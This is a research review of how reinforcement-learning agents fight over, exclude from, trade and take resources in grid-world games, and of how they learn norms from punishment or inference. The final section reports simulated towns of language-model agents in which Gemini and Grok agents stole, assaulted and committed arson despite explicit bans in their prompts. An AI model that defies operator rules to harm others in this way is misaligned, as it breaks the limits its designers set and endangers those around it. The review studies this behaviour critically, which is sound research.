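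The people in the mutual-taking sessions may not have invented their rule from nothing either, since most adults have been to a meal where everyone brings a dish and helps themselves to the rest. But they did work out that dragging away someone else's goods could serve as a form of trade, and a model that had fitted people well until then failed to account for this.

Whether agents can do something similar depends partly on which actions the researcher gives them. An agent that can only choose between "respect the holder" and "ignore the holder" will never come up with a rule about fields and houses. An agent that can step left, pick something up or put it down could develop such a rule as a pattern across many moves, but it has to search through far more combinations to find it. Reinforcement-learning agents usually start with small moves like these.

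## What do reinforcement-learning agents do when they can take resources or shut others out?

In the studies below, agents move around a grid world, a map divided into squares. At each step an agent can move, turn, stand still or use a tool such as a beam. No action is labelled "steal" or "respect", so the agent has to learn cooperation or defection as a policy, a rule that selects each action based on what the agent observes.

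Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced the term sequential social dilemma for games in which agents' policies put individual interests in conflict with the group's. To identify one, researchers have a cooperative policy and a defecting policy play in every pairing and enter the average rewards in a two-by-two table. Each agent must get more reward from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection or from being exploited. Two cooperators must also get more in total than an exploiter and its victim. Finally, agents must have a motive to defect, which can be greed, if exploiting a cooperator brings more reward than cooperating with it, or fear, if defecting against a defector brings more reward than cooperating with it.

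The grain example meets all these conditions and contains both motives, greed because 17 exceeds 10 and fear because 7 exceeds 0. In a grid world, though, agents can be more or less aggressive, so researchers have to decide how much aggression counts as defection.

### Fighting over apples

In the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples, each worth one unit of reward. A collected apple reappears after a fixed delay. Each agent also has a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward. Agents consume apples as they collect them, so neither holds anything the other could take, and the beam only keeps a rival away from unowned apples.

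Each agent has a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. After each experience, training moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus a discount factor times the highest estimate for the next step. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random to explore.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. An agent facing an aggressive rival did better by firing back, because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each had some time alone with the apples.

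These agents attacked more readily when they gave more weight to the future, because aiming at a rival uses up time now but brings extra apples later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps from now counts for 78 percent as much as an apple now, compared with 7 percent for a factor of 0.9.

In the repeated grain game, by contrast, a greater chance of meeting again made restraint easier. That result depended on agents remembering who had robbed whom. The agents in Gathering chose each action from their current view alone, so they could not decide whether to spare a rival based on whether it had spared them earlier.

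Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, so an agent with a small network may be peaceful because it lacks the skill to attack. Even patient agents did not learn to attack where apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them, and peace in either case is not evidence of a norm.

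### An orchard that can run out

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents collect. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a shared stock that agents can destroy. An empty spot with more than four apples nearby has a 10 percent chance of growing a new apple at each step. With one or two apples nearby, the chance is 1 percent. If none are left nearby, nothing grows there until the game restarts after about 1,000 steps. An agent hit by a beam leaves the game for 25 steps.

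The researchers tracked four measures, because an individual agent's reward says little about the state of the group.

| Measure | How it is calculated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency** | Total reward of all agents, divided by the number of steps | 2 if the group collects 2,000 apples in 1,000 steps |
| **Equality** | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | 1 if all harvest the same; 1/12 if one of twelve agents gets everything |
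| **Sustainability** | Average step at which agents collect apples | About 500 if they harvest evenly throughout; about 200 if the apples run out at step 400 |
| **Peace** | Average number of agents in play | 12 if no beam hits any of twelve agents |

At first the agents wandered at random and collected many apples. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it. After about 900 rounds, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random.

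The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 rounds. Agents had discovered that hitting a rival when apples were scarce left more for themselves, and they gradually started to do it when apples were less scarce too. The fighting kept some agents out of the game at all times, so fewer were harvesting and the apples had time to regrow, even though the agents had not learned to leave apples for each other. Efficiency rose slightly above its original level while peace declined.

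When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower. This direct comparison suggests that being able to exclude others helps. But agents can use the beam to attack as well as defend, and the sustainability measure records when they collect apples, not how many.

The researchers also compared policies that used the beam with policies that did not. After 3,000 rounds of training, each agent did better by firing the beam, whatever the others did, so self-interested agents would all fire. Yet the group's average return was highest when seven agents did not fire. Some exclusion helped the group, but individual incentives led to too much of it, much as each owner in the lock example ignored the effect on the neighbours.

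In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. That agent took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested slowly enough for the apples to regrow. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. The armed agent collected more apples than they did, despite its smaller area.

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents beams and put them on maps with walled regions. Inequality was greatest where each region had a single entrance, because one agent could guard it. The first agent to learn to do this could take most of the harvest for a long time. The others eventually caught up when the regions were equally rich, but never did when one region had denser, faster-growing apples.

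### Why exclusion can make a group richer

Suppose a patch holds ten apples, and each apple left overnight produces one more by morning, up to a limit of ten. An agent that has the patch to itself can eat five apples a day forever, because the five it leaves become ten by the next day.

If two agents share the patch, each can expect only one of those two apples, even if the other agent doesn't eat the first one that same evening, so waiting gains nothing. With three agents, one that waits gets back two thirds of an apple on average. Each agent then does best to eat everything it can on the first day, and nothing grows back.

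Now suppose one agent guards the patch. Guarding takes time in which it could have eaten two more apples a day, but it still eats three. After four days it has eaten 12, more than the ten apples the open patch would ever have supplied. Collective welfare has risen even though guarding is wasteful and the excluded agents get nothing.

In Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's exchange economy, people had a reason to let others in, because two specialists who trade produce far more than two people working alone. In the orchard, by contrast, an extra harvester contributes nothing and uses up the stock. Whether shutting people out makes a group richer therefore depends on what they would have done if let in. An agreed limit on harvesting could also protect the apples, without the inequality or the effort of guarding, but Perolat and colleagues' agents had no way to negotiate one.

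*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) built on these results with a collection of grid worlds for testing how trained agents behave with unfamiliar ones. In one world, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, so two agents have to guard a room together and trust each other not to strip it of apples.

The researchers found it difficult to train agents that trusted each other in this way. To provide suitable partners for the tests, they drew an invisible line down the middle of each room and penalised some agents during training for crossing it. These agents came to treat the line like a wall, although no physical barrier or rival defended it. Each guarded one entrance and harvested only its own side. Reinforcement-learning agents can therefore follow a rule about territory, but these agents learned it from the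 researchers' penalties, a form of central enforcement, rather than developing it themselves.

### Claims that others can erase

Melting Pot's Territory worlds come closer to ownership, because agents can mark resources as their own. The resources are blocks that also serve as walls. An agent claims a block by touching it or hitting it with a claiming beam, and the block then turns the agent's colour. After 100 steps, the claim becomes active and gives the agent an average of 0.01 units of reward per step. A block claimed at the start of a 1,000-step game therefore yields about nine units if the claim lasts.

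If an agent claims a rival's block, it has to wait another 100 steps before the block yields reward, so each change of owner loses about one unit of reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) shortened the wait to 25 steps, so a disputed block spends less time yielding nothing.

Agents can do more damage with a second beam. Two hits destroy a block permanently, so nobody can earn from it again. In the 2021 version, a single hit removes another agent for the rest of the game and leaves all of that agent's blocks unclaimed. The threat of retaliation is the main reason for restraint in the repeated grain game, and it is weaker here because a removed agent cannot retaliate.

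In one version, nine agents share an open map and have to divide it among themselves. In another, each agent starts in its own room, which suggests an obvious division. An agent can break through a wall, but this destroys part of the resource and leaves its own room unguarded. The neighbours then have a reason to invade that room, which leaves theirs unguarded too. The designers expected that one invasion could spread this way and make everyone poorer.

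The benchmark's scores do not directly test this argument about incentives, because they record how much reward agents earned alongside unfamiliar agents. An agent could score highly by keeping to its own room or by removing its neighbours early. To find out whether claims restrain agents, researchers would have to count how often agents paint over or destroy blocks that belong to others, especially when the owner is too far away to respond.

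Researchers still use the Territory test world. A 2025 study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* included a version in which agents start in a maze and move inward to claim walls. The study selected its test worlds based on how much earlier agents' scores had varied.

### Trade and obstruction around a campfire

*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes four agents that gather fruits and greens from patches in the corners of a map. An agent earns 1 unit of reward per step while it eats both foods, but only 0.1 while it eats one. At night, agents lose reward unless they stay close to a campfire in the centre. They rarely have time to gather both foods, so they have a reason to trade. They can pick up food and put it down, but they have no weapons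 and no built-in way to trade.

In four of the five main trials, the agents formed two trading pairs. The partners in each pair stand at least one square apart, put down half a unit of food each, then swap places and pick up what the other left. Trade appeared only after about 55,000 rounds of training, long after the agents had learned to gather food and return to the fire.

The gap between partners works as a private defence because it gives each one time to take its offer back if the other tries to grab food without leaving any. Garbus and Pollack took control of each agent in turn and tried to cheat its partner, but never succeeded. The gap prevents taking but, unlike a wall, still allows trade, and it requires only a few extra moves.

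The pairs' way of trading protected them less well from outsiders. The researchers stole from seven of the eight pairs by intercepting food during a swap. Some pairs refused to start trading while an outsider stood next to them, and some stopped after the first theft, but others ignored the thief. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, many agents would not trade with a member of the other pair. The agents seem to have learned how to deal with a particular partner rather than a general rule about whose food is whose.

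In the fifth trial, one agent gathered both foods and had little reason to trade. Two others, which Garbus and Pollack call Blue and Orange, shared a fruit patch, while a fourth, Pink, had a patch of greens to itself. Pink regularly dropped some greens away from Blue. Orange went to collect them, and Pink and Blue then traded undisturbed.

When the researchers took control of Pink and stopped it from leaving greens for Orange, Orange moved into the squares that Pink and Blue needed for their swap and got in their way. Garbus and Pollack compare leaving greens for Orange to tolerated theft, a term from anthropology for letting others take food because it isn't worth defending.

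The researchers estimate that losing half a unit of food reduces an agent's reward by about 0.5 units, while completing a swap increases it by about 4.5. Pink therefore benefits from conceding half a unit if this raises its chance of completing one swap by more than about 11 percentage points.

Pink made the concession every time Garbus and Pollack ran the trained agents, but this was a single trial, which alone would be weak evidence for a general pattern. They also report tolerated theft in three of ten further trials, in which one food was more plentiful than the other. That makes four of 15 trials, enough to show that the first case was not a fluke. They describe only the first in detail, so it is less clear how closely the others resembled it.

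The pattern alone is not enough to support the paper's interpretation. Orange takes only food that Pink has put down and left, so "theft" is a loose description. If Orange obstructs trades to get greens from Pink, those greens are closer to protection money. But Orange may just go where food is likely to appear on the ground, which is next to Pink and Blue when Pink leaves nothing elsewhere. The experiment shows that Orange's behaviour depends on whether Pink leaves food elsewhere, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

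Researchers could replace Orange with an agent that never obstructs anyone and continue training the others. If Pink gradually stopped leaving greens, this would support the view that it had been leaving them to avoid obstruction. Researchers could also place greens near Orange themselves. If Orange then left the traders alone, it would be responding to available food, regardless of who supplied it.

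### A test with removable locks

None of these experiments turns optional defence on and off in an economy where agents produce and trade goods. Perolat and colleagues came closest when they removed the beam, but their agents harvested a shared stock and had nothing to trade. Garbus and Pollack's agents could trade but could not buy protection.

Recent work has addressed other problems. Agents that learn independently often end up in mutual defection, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by changing the rewards used in training. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours, and the difference between that reward and a neighbour's average then passes from one to the other. In the grain game, a raider with 17 units and a victim averaging 0 would swap rewards, so the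 raider would gain nothing by robbing a peaceful neighbour. But the researchers build this exchange into every agent, so it is closer to an imposed rule than to a norm the agents developed. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a newcomer can learn a norm, but the researchers script both the norm and the agents that already follow it.

Fruit Market, a 2022 environment described by Garbus and Pollack, could provide a basis for the missing test. Some agents are better at producing apples and others at producing bananas, and each kind prefers the fruit it is worse at producing. Agents learned to trade when the software carried out agreed exchanges automatically. When they had to exchange goods by putting them down and picking them up, they learned not to give anything away, and no trade developed. This suggests that insecure exchange can prevent agents from benefiting from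 specialisation, as in the laboratory economy, but it does not show how private defence would change the outcome.

Researchers could add taking and several kinds of protection to such an economy, and train separate groups under the following conditions.

| Condition | Can agents take goods? | Optional defence | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | No | None | What groups earn when taking is impossible |
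| **Exposed** | Yes | None | Compared with Secure: the loss from taking |
| **Visible lock** | Yes | Stops taking but allows trade | Compared with Exposed: the effect of optional defence |
| **Hidden lock** | Yes | Same, but others cannot see it | Compared with Visible lock: displacement and signs of distrust |
| **Wall** | Yes | Stops both taking and trade | Compared with Visible lock: the cost of isolation |
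| **Beam** | Yes | Removes another agent for a time | Compared with Visible lock: the effect of a defence that can also attack |

Each defence should take the same effort to use, or differences in effort could explain the results. Researchers would also need to run every condition twice, once with crops that grow back regardless of earlier harvests and once with a stock that agents can exhaust. If walls raised welfare only in the second case, the benefit would come from preventing overuse rather than from stopping theft.

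Total reward alone would not explain a difference between conditions. Researchers would also have to record output, trade, attempts to take resources, time spent on defence and the losses of agents without protection. Otherwise, a group in which locks only redirect thieves could look the same as one in which locks lead agents to produce more.

The test would need many separately trained groups, because a small number could easily miss a pattern. One that appears in four of 15 trials, like the concessions to Orange, has about a 21 percent chance of being absent from five further trials, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of being absent from 20. Training 20 groups in each of the 12 combinations would take 240 runs. Garbus and Pollack needed up to four days on one graphics card before agents traded reliably. At that speed, the test would take up to 960 days on one card, or about a month on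 32.

After training, researchers could remove the locks while keeping the agents' weights fixed. If the agents took unguarded goods at once, only the locks had been stopping them. If they left the goods alone, the researchers could let learning resume. If the agents then began taking goods again, that would suggest their restraint had been a habit learned when locks made taking useless. If they still left the goods alone after discovering that they could profit by taking them, the locks could no longer explain their restraint.

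## Can reinforcement-learning agents acquire shared rules from each other's punishments?

In most of the grid worlds described so far, agents hit each other to get more food. A bystander who punishes a thief doesn't have that incentive. Suppose B robs A's barn, and C, who has lost nothing, can give up two units of its own grain to make B lose ten. If C does so, it ends up with two units less grain than if it had done nothing. *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma* uses payoffs that put punishers at the same disadvantage. An agent that cooperates and fines defectors earns as much as a plain cooperator when it meets a cooperator, but less when it meets a defector.

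C's sacrifice is worthwhile only if B stops raiding. B gains seven units from a raid, so a fine of ten deters it only if the chance of a fine is above 70 percent. Until enough others punish too, C keeps making the sacrifice while its neighbours continue to raid. B also has to discover which of its many earlier actions provoked the fine. Agents that start with no knowledge therefore have to learn what others punish while those others are still learning whether punishing is worthwhile.

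### Poisonous berries and a pointless taboo

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) solved part of this problem for their agents by fixing the rule in advance and rewarding those that enforced it. Eight agents at a time forage for berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. Berries are plentiful, so the agents have little reason to compete. One colour is poisonous, and an agent that eats it gets only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later.

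The poison has reduced the agent's score by 36 points by the time the agent has eaten twelve more berries. But the loss begins long after the agent eats the poisonous berry, when it has usually eaten several other colours, so the cause is hard to trace. Agents that had to discover this alone never learned to avoid the poison.

In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The software changed the colour of any agent that ate one, and every other agent could see this mark. Each agent had a beam that took 35 points from its target and 20 from its user. If the target was marked, the software gave the user 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and removed the mark. The group as a whole still lost 20 points when an agent hit a marked target, and it lost 55 when the target was unmarked.

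The third condition added what the researchers call a silly rule, a taboo on berries of a second colour, which were harmless. Agents with two taboos spent less time poisoned than agents with one, even though the second taboo made them give up good berries and lose points by punishing each other over them.

Köster and colleagues explain this by the different skills needed to enforce a rule and to obey it. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry that agent ate, so the silly rule gave agents more practice at enforcement. To obey a taboo, an agent must recognise the particular berry, which it can learn by trial and error much faster if the others punish each mistake quickly and reliably.

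The agents learned in an order that fits this account. They first stopped hitting unmarked neighbours, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) also compared 15 separately trained populations in each condition. With one taboo, populations that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was −0.50 and not quite statistically significant. Some populations may simply have learned everything faster, so the comparison between conditions is stronger evidence than these correlations.

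The benefit to collective welfare was more limited. When the researchers divided training into ten periods and corrected for making ten comparisons, total reward was clearly higher with the silly rule only in the third and fourth periods. The reward lost by maintaining a useless taboo may have cancelled its benefit later on. They published the final version of the study in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

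Köster and colleagues compare their setting to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" declared which acts were unlawful but private individuals had to punish offenders. People could take an outlaw's property without repercussions. The comparison suits the payoffs because the beam in effect moves 35 points from the offender to the punisher. Punishment is therefore a form of taking, which the rule permits against some agents and makes unprofitable against others.

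### Learning the rule from the punishments

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the agents determine the content of the rule. Whenever one agent had another within range of its beam, every agent received a record of what the first one saw and whether it fired. Firing counted as disapproval and not firing as approval. Each agent used these records to train a classifier, a separate neural network that predicts whether an agent seeing a given image would fire.

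If the classifier gives a probability *q* that an agent will fire, its error is −log *q* when the agent fires and −log(1 − *q*) when it doesn't. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11 if the agent fires and 2.3 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average error.

The agent then receives an internal reward based on its own classifier. It gets a bonus for firing when *q* is at least 0.5 and a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for firing when *q* is lower. It gets neither if it doesn't fire. The bonus helps offset the effort of punishing, as the 35 points did in the experiment with poisonous berries, but here the agents' own earlier conduct determines which targets are worth hitting.

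A small chance difference in whom agents fire at can grow into a rule this way. Agents hold fire far more often than they fire, so the training procedure gives the two kinds of event equal total weight. This pushes *q* above 0.5 for any scene in which agents fire more often than average, even if they rarely fire. Suppose agents meet equally many grey and red neighbours, and by chance fire at 4 percent of the grey ones and 2 percent of the red ones. With this weighting, an accurate classifier predicts fire for grey and none for red. Every agent then earns a bonus for hitting grey neighbours and a penalty for hitting red ones, so the gap widens. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

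They tested these agents in two grid worlds where a group prospers only if enough members work and most of them do the same work. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and berries of each colour grow faster the more patches have that colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time away from eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others. In a version of the game Clean Up, agents eat apples that grow beside a polluted river. The river has two kinds of pollution, and no apples grow if the agents clean both equally.

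In both worlds, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and can turn grey when it eats, so others can recognise agents that have not worked lately. The first hit from a beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from it and removes it for another 25 steps.

Groups with classifiers earned more in total than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups in the berry world and 10 in the river world. In the berry world, the leading colour came to occupy more than half the patches on average. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry world and rose in the river world, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom the agents hit and when.

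Agents that learned only from the punishments they witnessed did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as those with access to every record. A norm may therefore spread more easily where news of punishments travels, for example through gossip.

### A rule that nobody preferred

Some groups in the berry world settled on blue, which was no agent's favourite. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each patch yields berries at a rate equal to its colour's share of all patches, and agents eat whatever grows. The table gives the reward an agent gets from eating at an average patch.

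| What the group plants | Agents that favour red | Agents that favour green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares of all three** | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| **Only blue** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only red** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Only green** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Every agent earns more when the berries are blue than when the colours are mixed. A complete switch from blue to red would double the reward of half the agents and leave the other half's unchanged. But a lone agent that replants one blue patch in red gains almost nothing, because a rare colour hardly grows, and the others may punish it. If agents happen to plant blue early and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved, and the group keeps planting blue. Vinitsky and colleagues noticed a little drift among the groups with mostly blue berries, perhaps because no agent preferred blue.

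Agents could acquire a bad rule about possession in the same way. They can also use the beam to drive away competitors, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that some of the first patterns the classifiers learned were as simple as hitting anyone who might compete for a visible berry. If agents in a world with private stocks began by hitting holders to take their goods, the classifiers might learn that hitting holders is approved. The group would then enforce a norm in favour of robbery, much like the intruder-wins rule in the hawk-dove game.

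### Inferring rules without punishment

People also learn rules by watching what others don't do. A newcomer who sees hungry villagers walk past ripe apples may guess that the apples belong to someone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason this way. Each agent assumes that everyone follows the same rules while otherwise pursuing their own interests, and infers which rules best explain the others' behavior.

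The researchers gave each agent a list of 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not stepping onto a square with an apple on someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once more than 30 percent of it is dirty. Each agent starts by assigning every rule a probability of 5 percent. When it observes an action, it calculates how likely that action would be with and without the rule, and updates the rule's probability using Bayes' theorem.

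For example, suppose a neighbour beside an apple on foreign territory would leave it alone 80 percent of the time if a rule protected it, and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The odds in favour of the rule start at 1 to 19 and multiply by four each time the neighbour leaves such an apple. After four such observations the probability is 93 percent. A fifth raises it to 98 percent, above the 95 percent threshold for obeying the rule in the researchers' first experiments. Each time the neighbour takes the apple, the odds fall by a factor of four.

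The researchers gave agents a reason to obey by subtracting 1 point whenever an agent breaks a prohibition it believes in, and no agent punishes another. An apple is worth 1 point and each action also subtracts 0.01, so a forbidden apple is no longer worth fetching.

In the first experiment, one newcomer joined three experienced agents that already followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn by trial and error can need millions. It had more trouble learning that farmers must pay the agents that clean the river. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such rule existed.

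The newcomer also adopted too many rules. By the end it had learned 83 percent of the real ones, but only 32 percent of the rules it had adopted were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and others described situations that never occurred. For instance, it inferred that moving was forbidden when more than 55 percent of the river was dirty, because regular cleaning always kept the river cleaner than that.

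Through this error, private defence could help create a norm that outlasts the defence itself. If good locks keep agents from taking each other's goods, a newcomer that overlooks the locks could infer that taking is forbidden and refrain for that reason. Others could then learn the rule from its restraint. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not test this.

Groups that followed all five rules collected more reward than groups that followed none, and their total kept rising. Few of their apple fields dried out, while the share of dried-out fields grew rapidly in groups without the rules. These gains are only weak evidence about property, though one of the five rules protected apples on foreign territory. Cleaning the river seems to have made the largest difference, because pollution slowed the growth of apples everywhere.

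Three learners that started without any experienced agents still came to agree on some rules. Two of the ten most common rules resemble property norms. One forbids entering anyone else's territory, and the other forbids only taking apples there. Each appeared in about four of the 13 runs. (The paper prints 0.31 percent, but this must be a proportion, since one run out of 13 is nearly 8 percent.) A ban on moving while facing east was more common, appearing in about six runs.

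The property rules are still the closest these studies come to respect for possession. The territories were only coloured areas on the map, with no walls, and nobody retaliated against trespassers. But the agents selected a property rule rather than inventing one. Ten of the 68 candidate rules already mentioned property, and the map showed whose territory was whose. Useless rules were equally successful, which suggests that the agents did not select the property rule for its benefits.

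In a group of six agents, where newcomers replaced members who died, the prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations often disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, because they applied only to agents in a certain role and newcomers had few chances to see anyone fulfil them. This is weak evidence that norms against taking could also persist, since they are prohibitions that apply to everyone.

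### From forbidden berries to stolen goods

Most of the rules in these experiments concern eating, planting and cleaning. Theft is harder to recognise, because an agent that carries off a sack of grain could be stealing it, accepting a gift or collecting a debt, depending on what the holder agreed to. Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier judges a single image, which works because each agent's colour shows what work it did last. They compare this to a parent who can scold a child with chocolate on its face without having seen it eat the cookie. Stealing grain leaves no such visible trace. The researchers suggest a classifier that views short videos, which could help if a witness saw the theft.

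The designers also supplied at least one motive that real agents would need to have already.

| | Where the rule comes from | Why agents punish | Why agents comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Köster and colleagues** | The software marks offenders | They gain 15 points | Punishment costs 35 points |
| **Vinitsky and colleagues** | The agents' own early punishments | Built-in reward for agreeing with the group | Hits freeze or remove them, and some cost points |
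| **Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan** | Inference from a list of 68 rules | They don't | Built-in cost of breaking a rule they believe in |

The first two studies show decentralised enforcement, in which agents punish each other without a central authority. The agents that comply may be just as selfish as before. In the third study, agents follow the rules without enforcement because the researchers made rule-breaking unpleasant in itself. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that this is a realistic option for software, since designers can often build agents that want to comply. This approach does not help when agents from different designers meet and some lack that motive.

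A more recent method also relies on a built-in motive, in this case to help the worst-off. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, gave each agent a bonus of 0.4 for an action that improved the well-being of the worst-off member of the group, and a penalty of 0.4 for passing up a chance to do so. In one of their worlds, four agents harvest berries from separate allotments, some richer than others, and can throw berries to each other. Societies of these agents had higher welfare and less inequality than societies without the bonus. But the software prevented agents from harvesting outside their own allotments, so they had no opportunity to learn not to steal.

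Köster and colleagues came closer to testing whether restraint lasts without enforcement. In 2021 they switched off learning in trained agents and placed each one alone in a room with a single berry and no one to punish it. Agents trained with two taboos still avoided both the poisonous berry and the harmless one. This was probably habit, so an agent that resumed learning alone in the room would probably start eating the harmless berry again, since it was worth four points.

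Enforcement can also weaken after it succeeds. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps because, when training continued, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing what others punish, the classifiers receive no more examples of it and stop classifying it as forbidden. Another is that agents that had begun to cooperate were still hit by accident, which trained the classifiers to recommend punishing them. In Köster and colleagues' 2020 experiments, some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, while those that also had the silly rule did not.

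## Do language-model agents in simulated societies steal, and do rules stop them?

The reinforcement-learning agents that foraged for berries had no notion of a forbidden act until others punished them. Language-model agents already have one from their training text, so if they don't steal from each other, they may be reproducing what they learned there, following an instruction, or keeping to a norm they developed together. Researchers have built simulated societies that forbid theft, don't mention it, or encourage it, and comparing them helps to tell these explanations apart.

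### Five towns with the same ban

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town that their company, Emergence AI, built to observe language-model agents over long periods. They ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four of the copies each used a different model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed all four.

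Each agent began with three credits, which it needed to recharge its energy. An agent whose energy reached zero died. Agents could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. They could also use a tool called "steal compute credits" on a nearby agent. The thief took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, and ran home, but the victim and any bystanders knew who had done it. Other tools let agents punch each other and set buildings on fire.

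Akkil and colleagues say that they banned theft in the town's constitution, the agents' prompts and the tool descriptions. The prompt calls stealing illegal and risky, and the tool description calls it a criminal act. But the constitution's five founding articles don't mention theft, so the ban seems to have come from the prompt and the tool description. Other instructions worked against the ban. The prompt suggests that agents can gain influence by punching or intimidating others, before adding that violence is criminal, and one role's description includes the words "take what you can".

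The researchers counted each successful punch, theft or arson as a crime. Fortune (2026) reports 183 crimes in the Grok town and none in the Claude town. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports 683 in the Gemini town. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the other two totals.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of ten | Course of crime |
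|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0 | 10 | None |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 2 | 0 | Almost none before all the agents died |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 183 | 0 | Rapid rise until all died within four days |
| **Mixed** | 352 | 3 | Rapid rise, then a plateau |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 683 | 10 | Steady rise for the whole 15 days |

Crime and survival were only loosely related. All the Gemini agents survived despite 683 crimes, whereas the GPT-5-mini agents ran out of energy within a week because, according to Huxiu, they discussed cooperation and never earned anything. They could have stolen credits to stay alive but rarely did, though this may just have been passivity, since they also failed to earn credits.

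Theft made up about 10 percent of crimes in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues' counts for each agent add up to 24 thefts, 55 arsons and 158 acts of violence, at least one of which was only a threat. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 20 of the thefts. These figures are rough, since they total 237 rather than the 352 Huxiu reports, and the paper gives Flora 28 arsons in one place and 56 in another. For the Grok town, Huxiu reports six arsons and over a hundred assaults, which would leave at most about 77 thefts. The total of 683 for the Gemini town combines all three kinds of crime, so the number of thefts is unclear.

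### What can five towns show about a rule?

The ban clearly did not stop the Gemini and Grok agents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise found that warnings and instructions to be fair often failed when agents gained by exploiting others and nothing enforced the instructions. It is less clear whether the ban affected the Claude agents. They may have obeyed it, or they may have had no inclination to steal anyway. To find out, the company would have to run the same town without the ban.

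Even perfect obedience would not show that a norm had emerged, because the designers supplied the rule. The Claude agents did adopt their own rules about credits. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax that redistributed credits from inactive agents. But Flora, the agent that proposed the tax, had instructions in its role description to push for taxes and penalties, along with a statement that the economy should punish inaction.

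Akkil and colleagues mention that the group learning restraint is one possible explanation for the plateau in the mixed town. A simpler reading of the company's graph, from the blog alphai.cz (2026), is that crime stopped when seven of the ten agents had died. Flora and Mira committed 91 percent of the violations in the count by agent, and Mira eventually cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Losing one such agent could flatten the curve even if the others behaved as before.

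The researchers also argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Violations made up 4.6 percent of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. However, much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation, so Grok agents with fewer Grok neighbours may have had fewer attacks to retaliate against. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, who held three of the ten roles.

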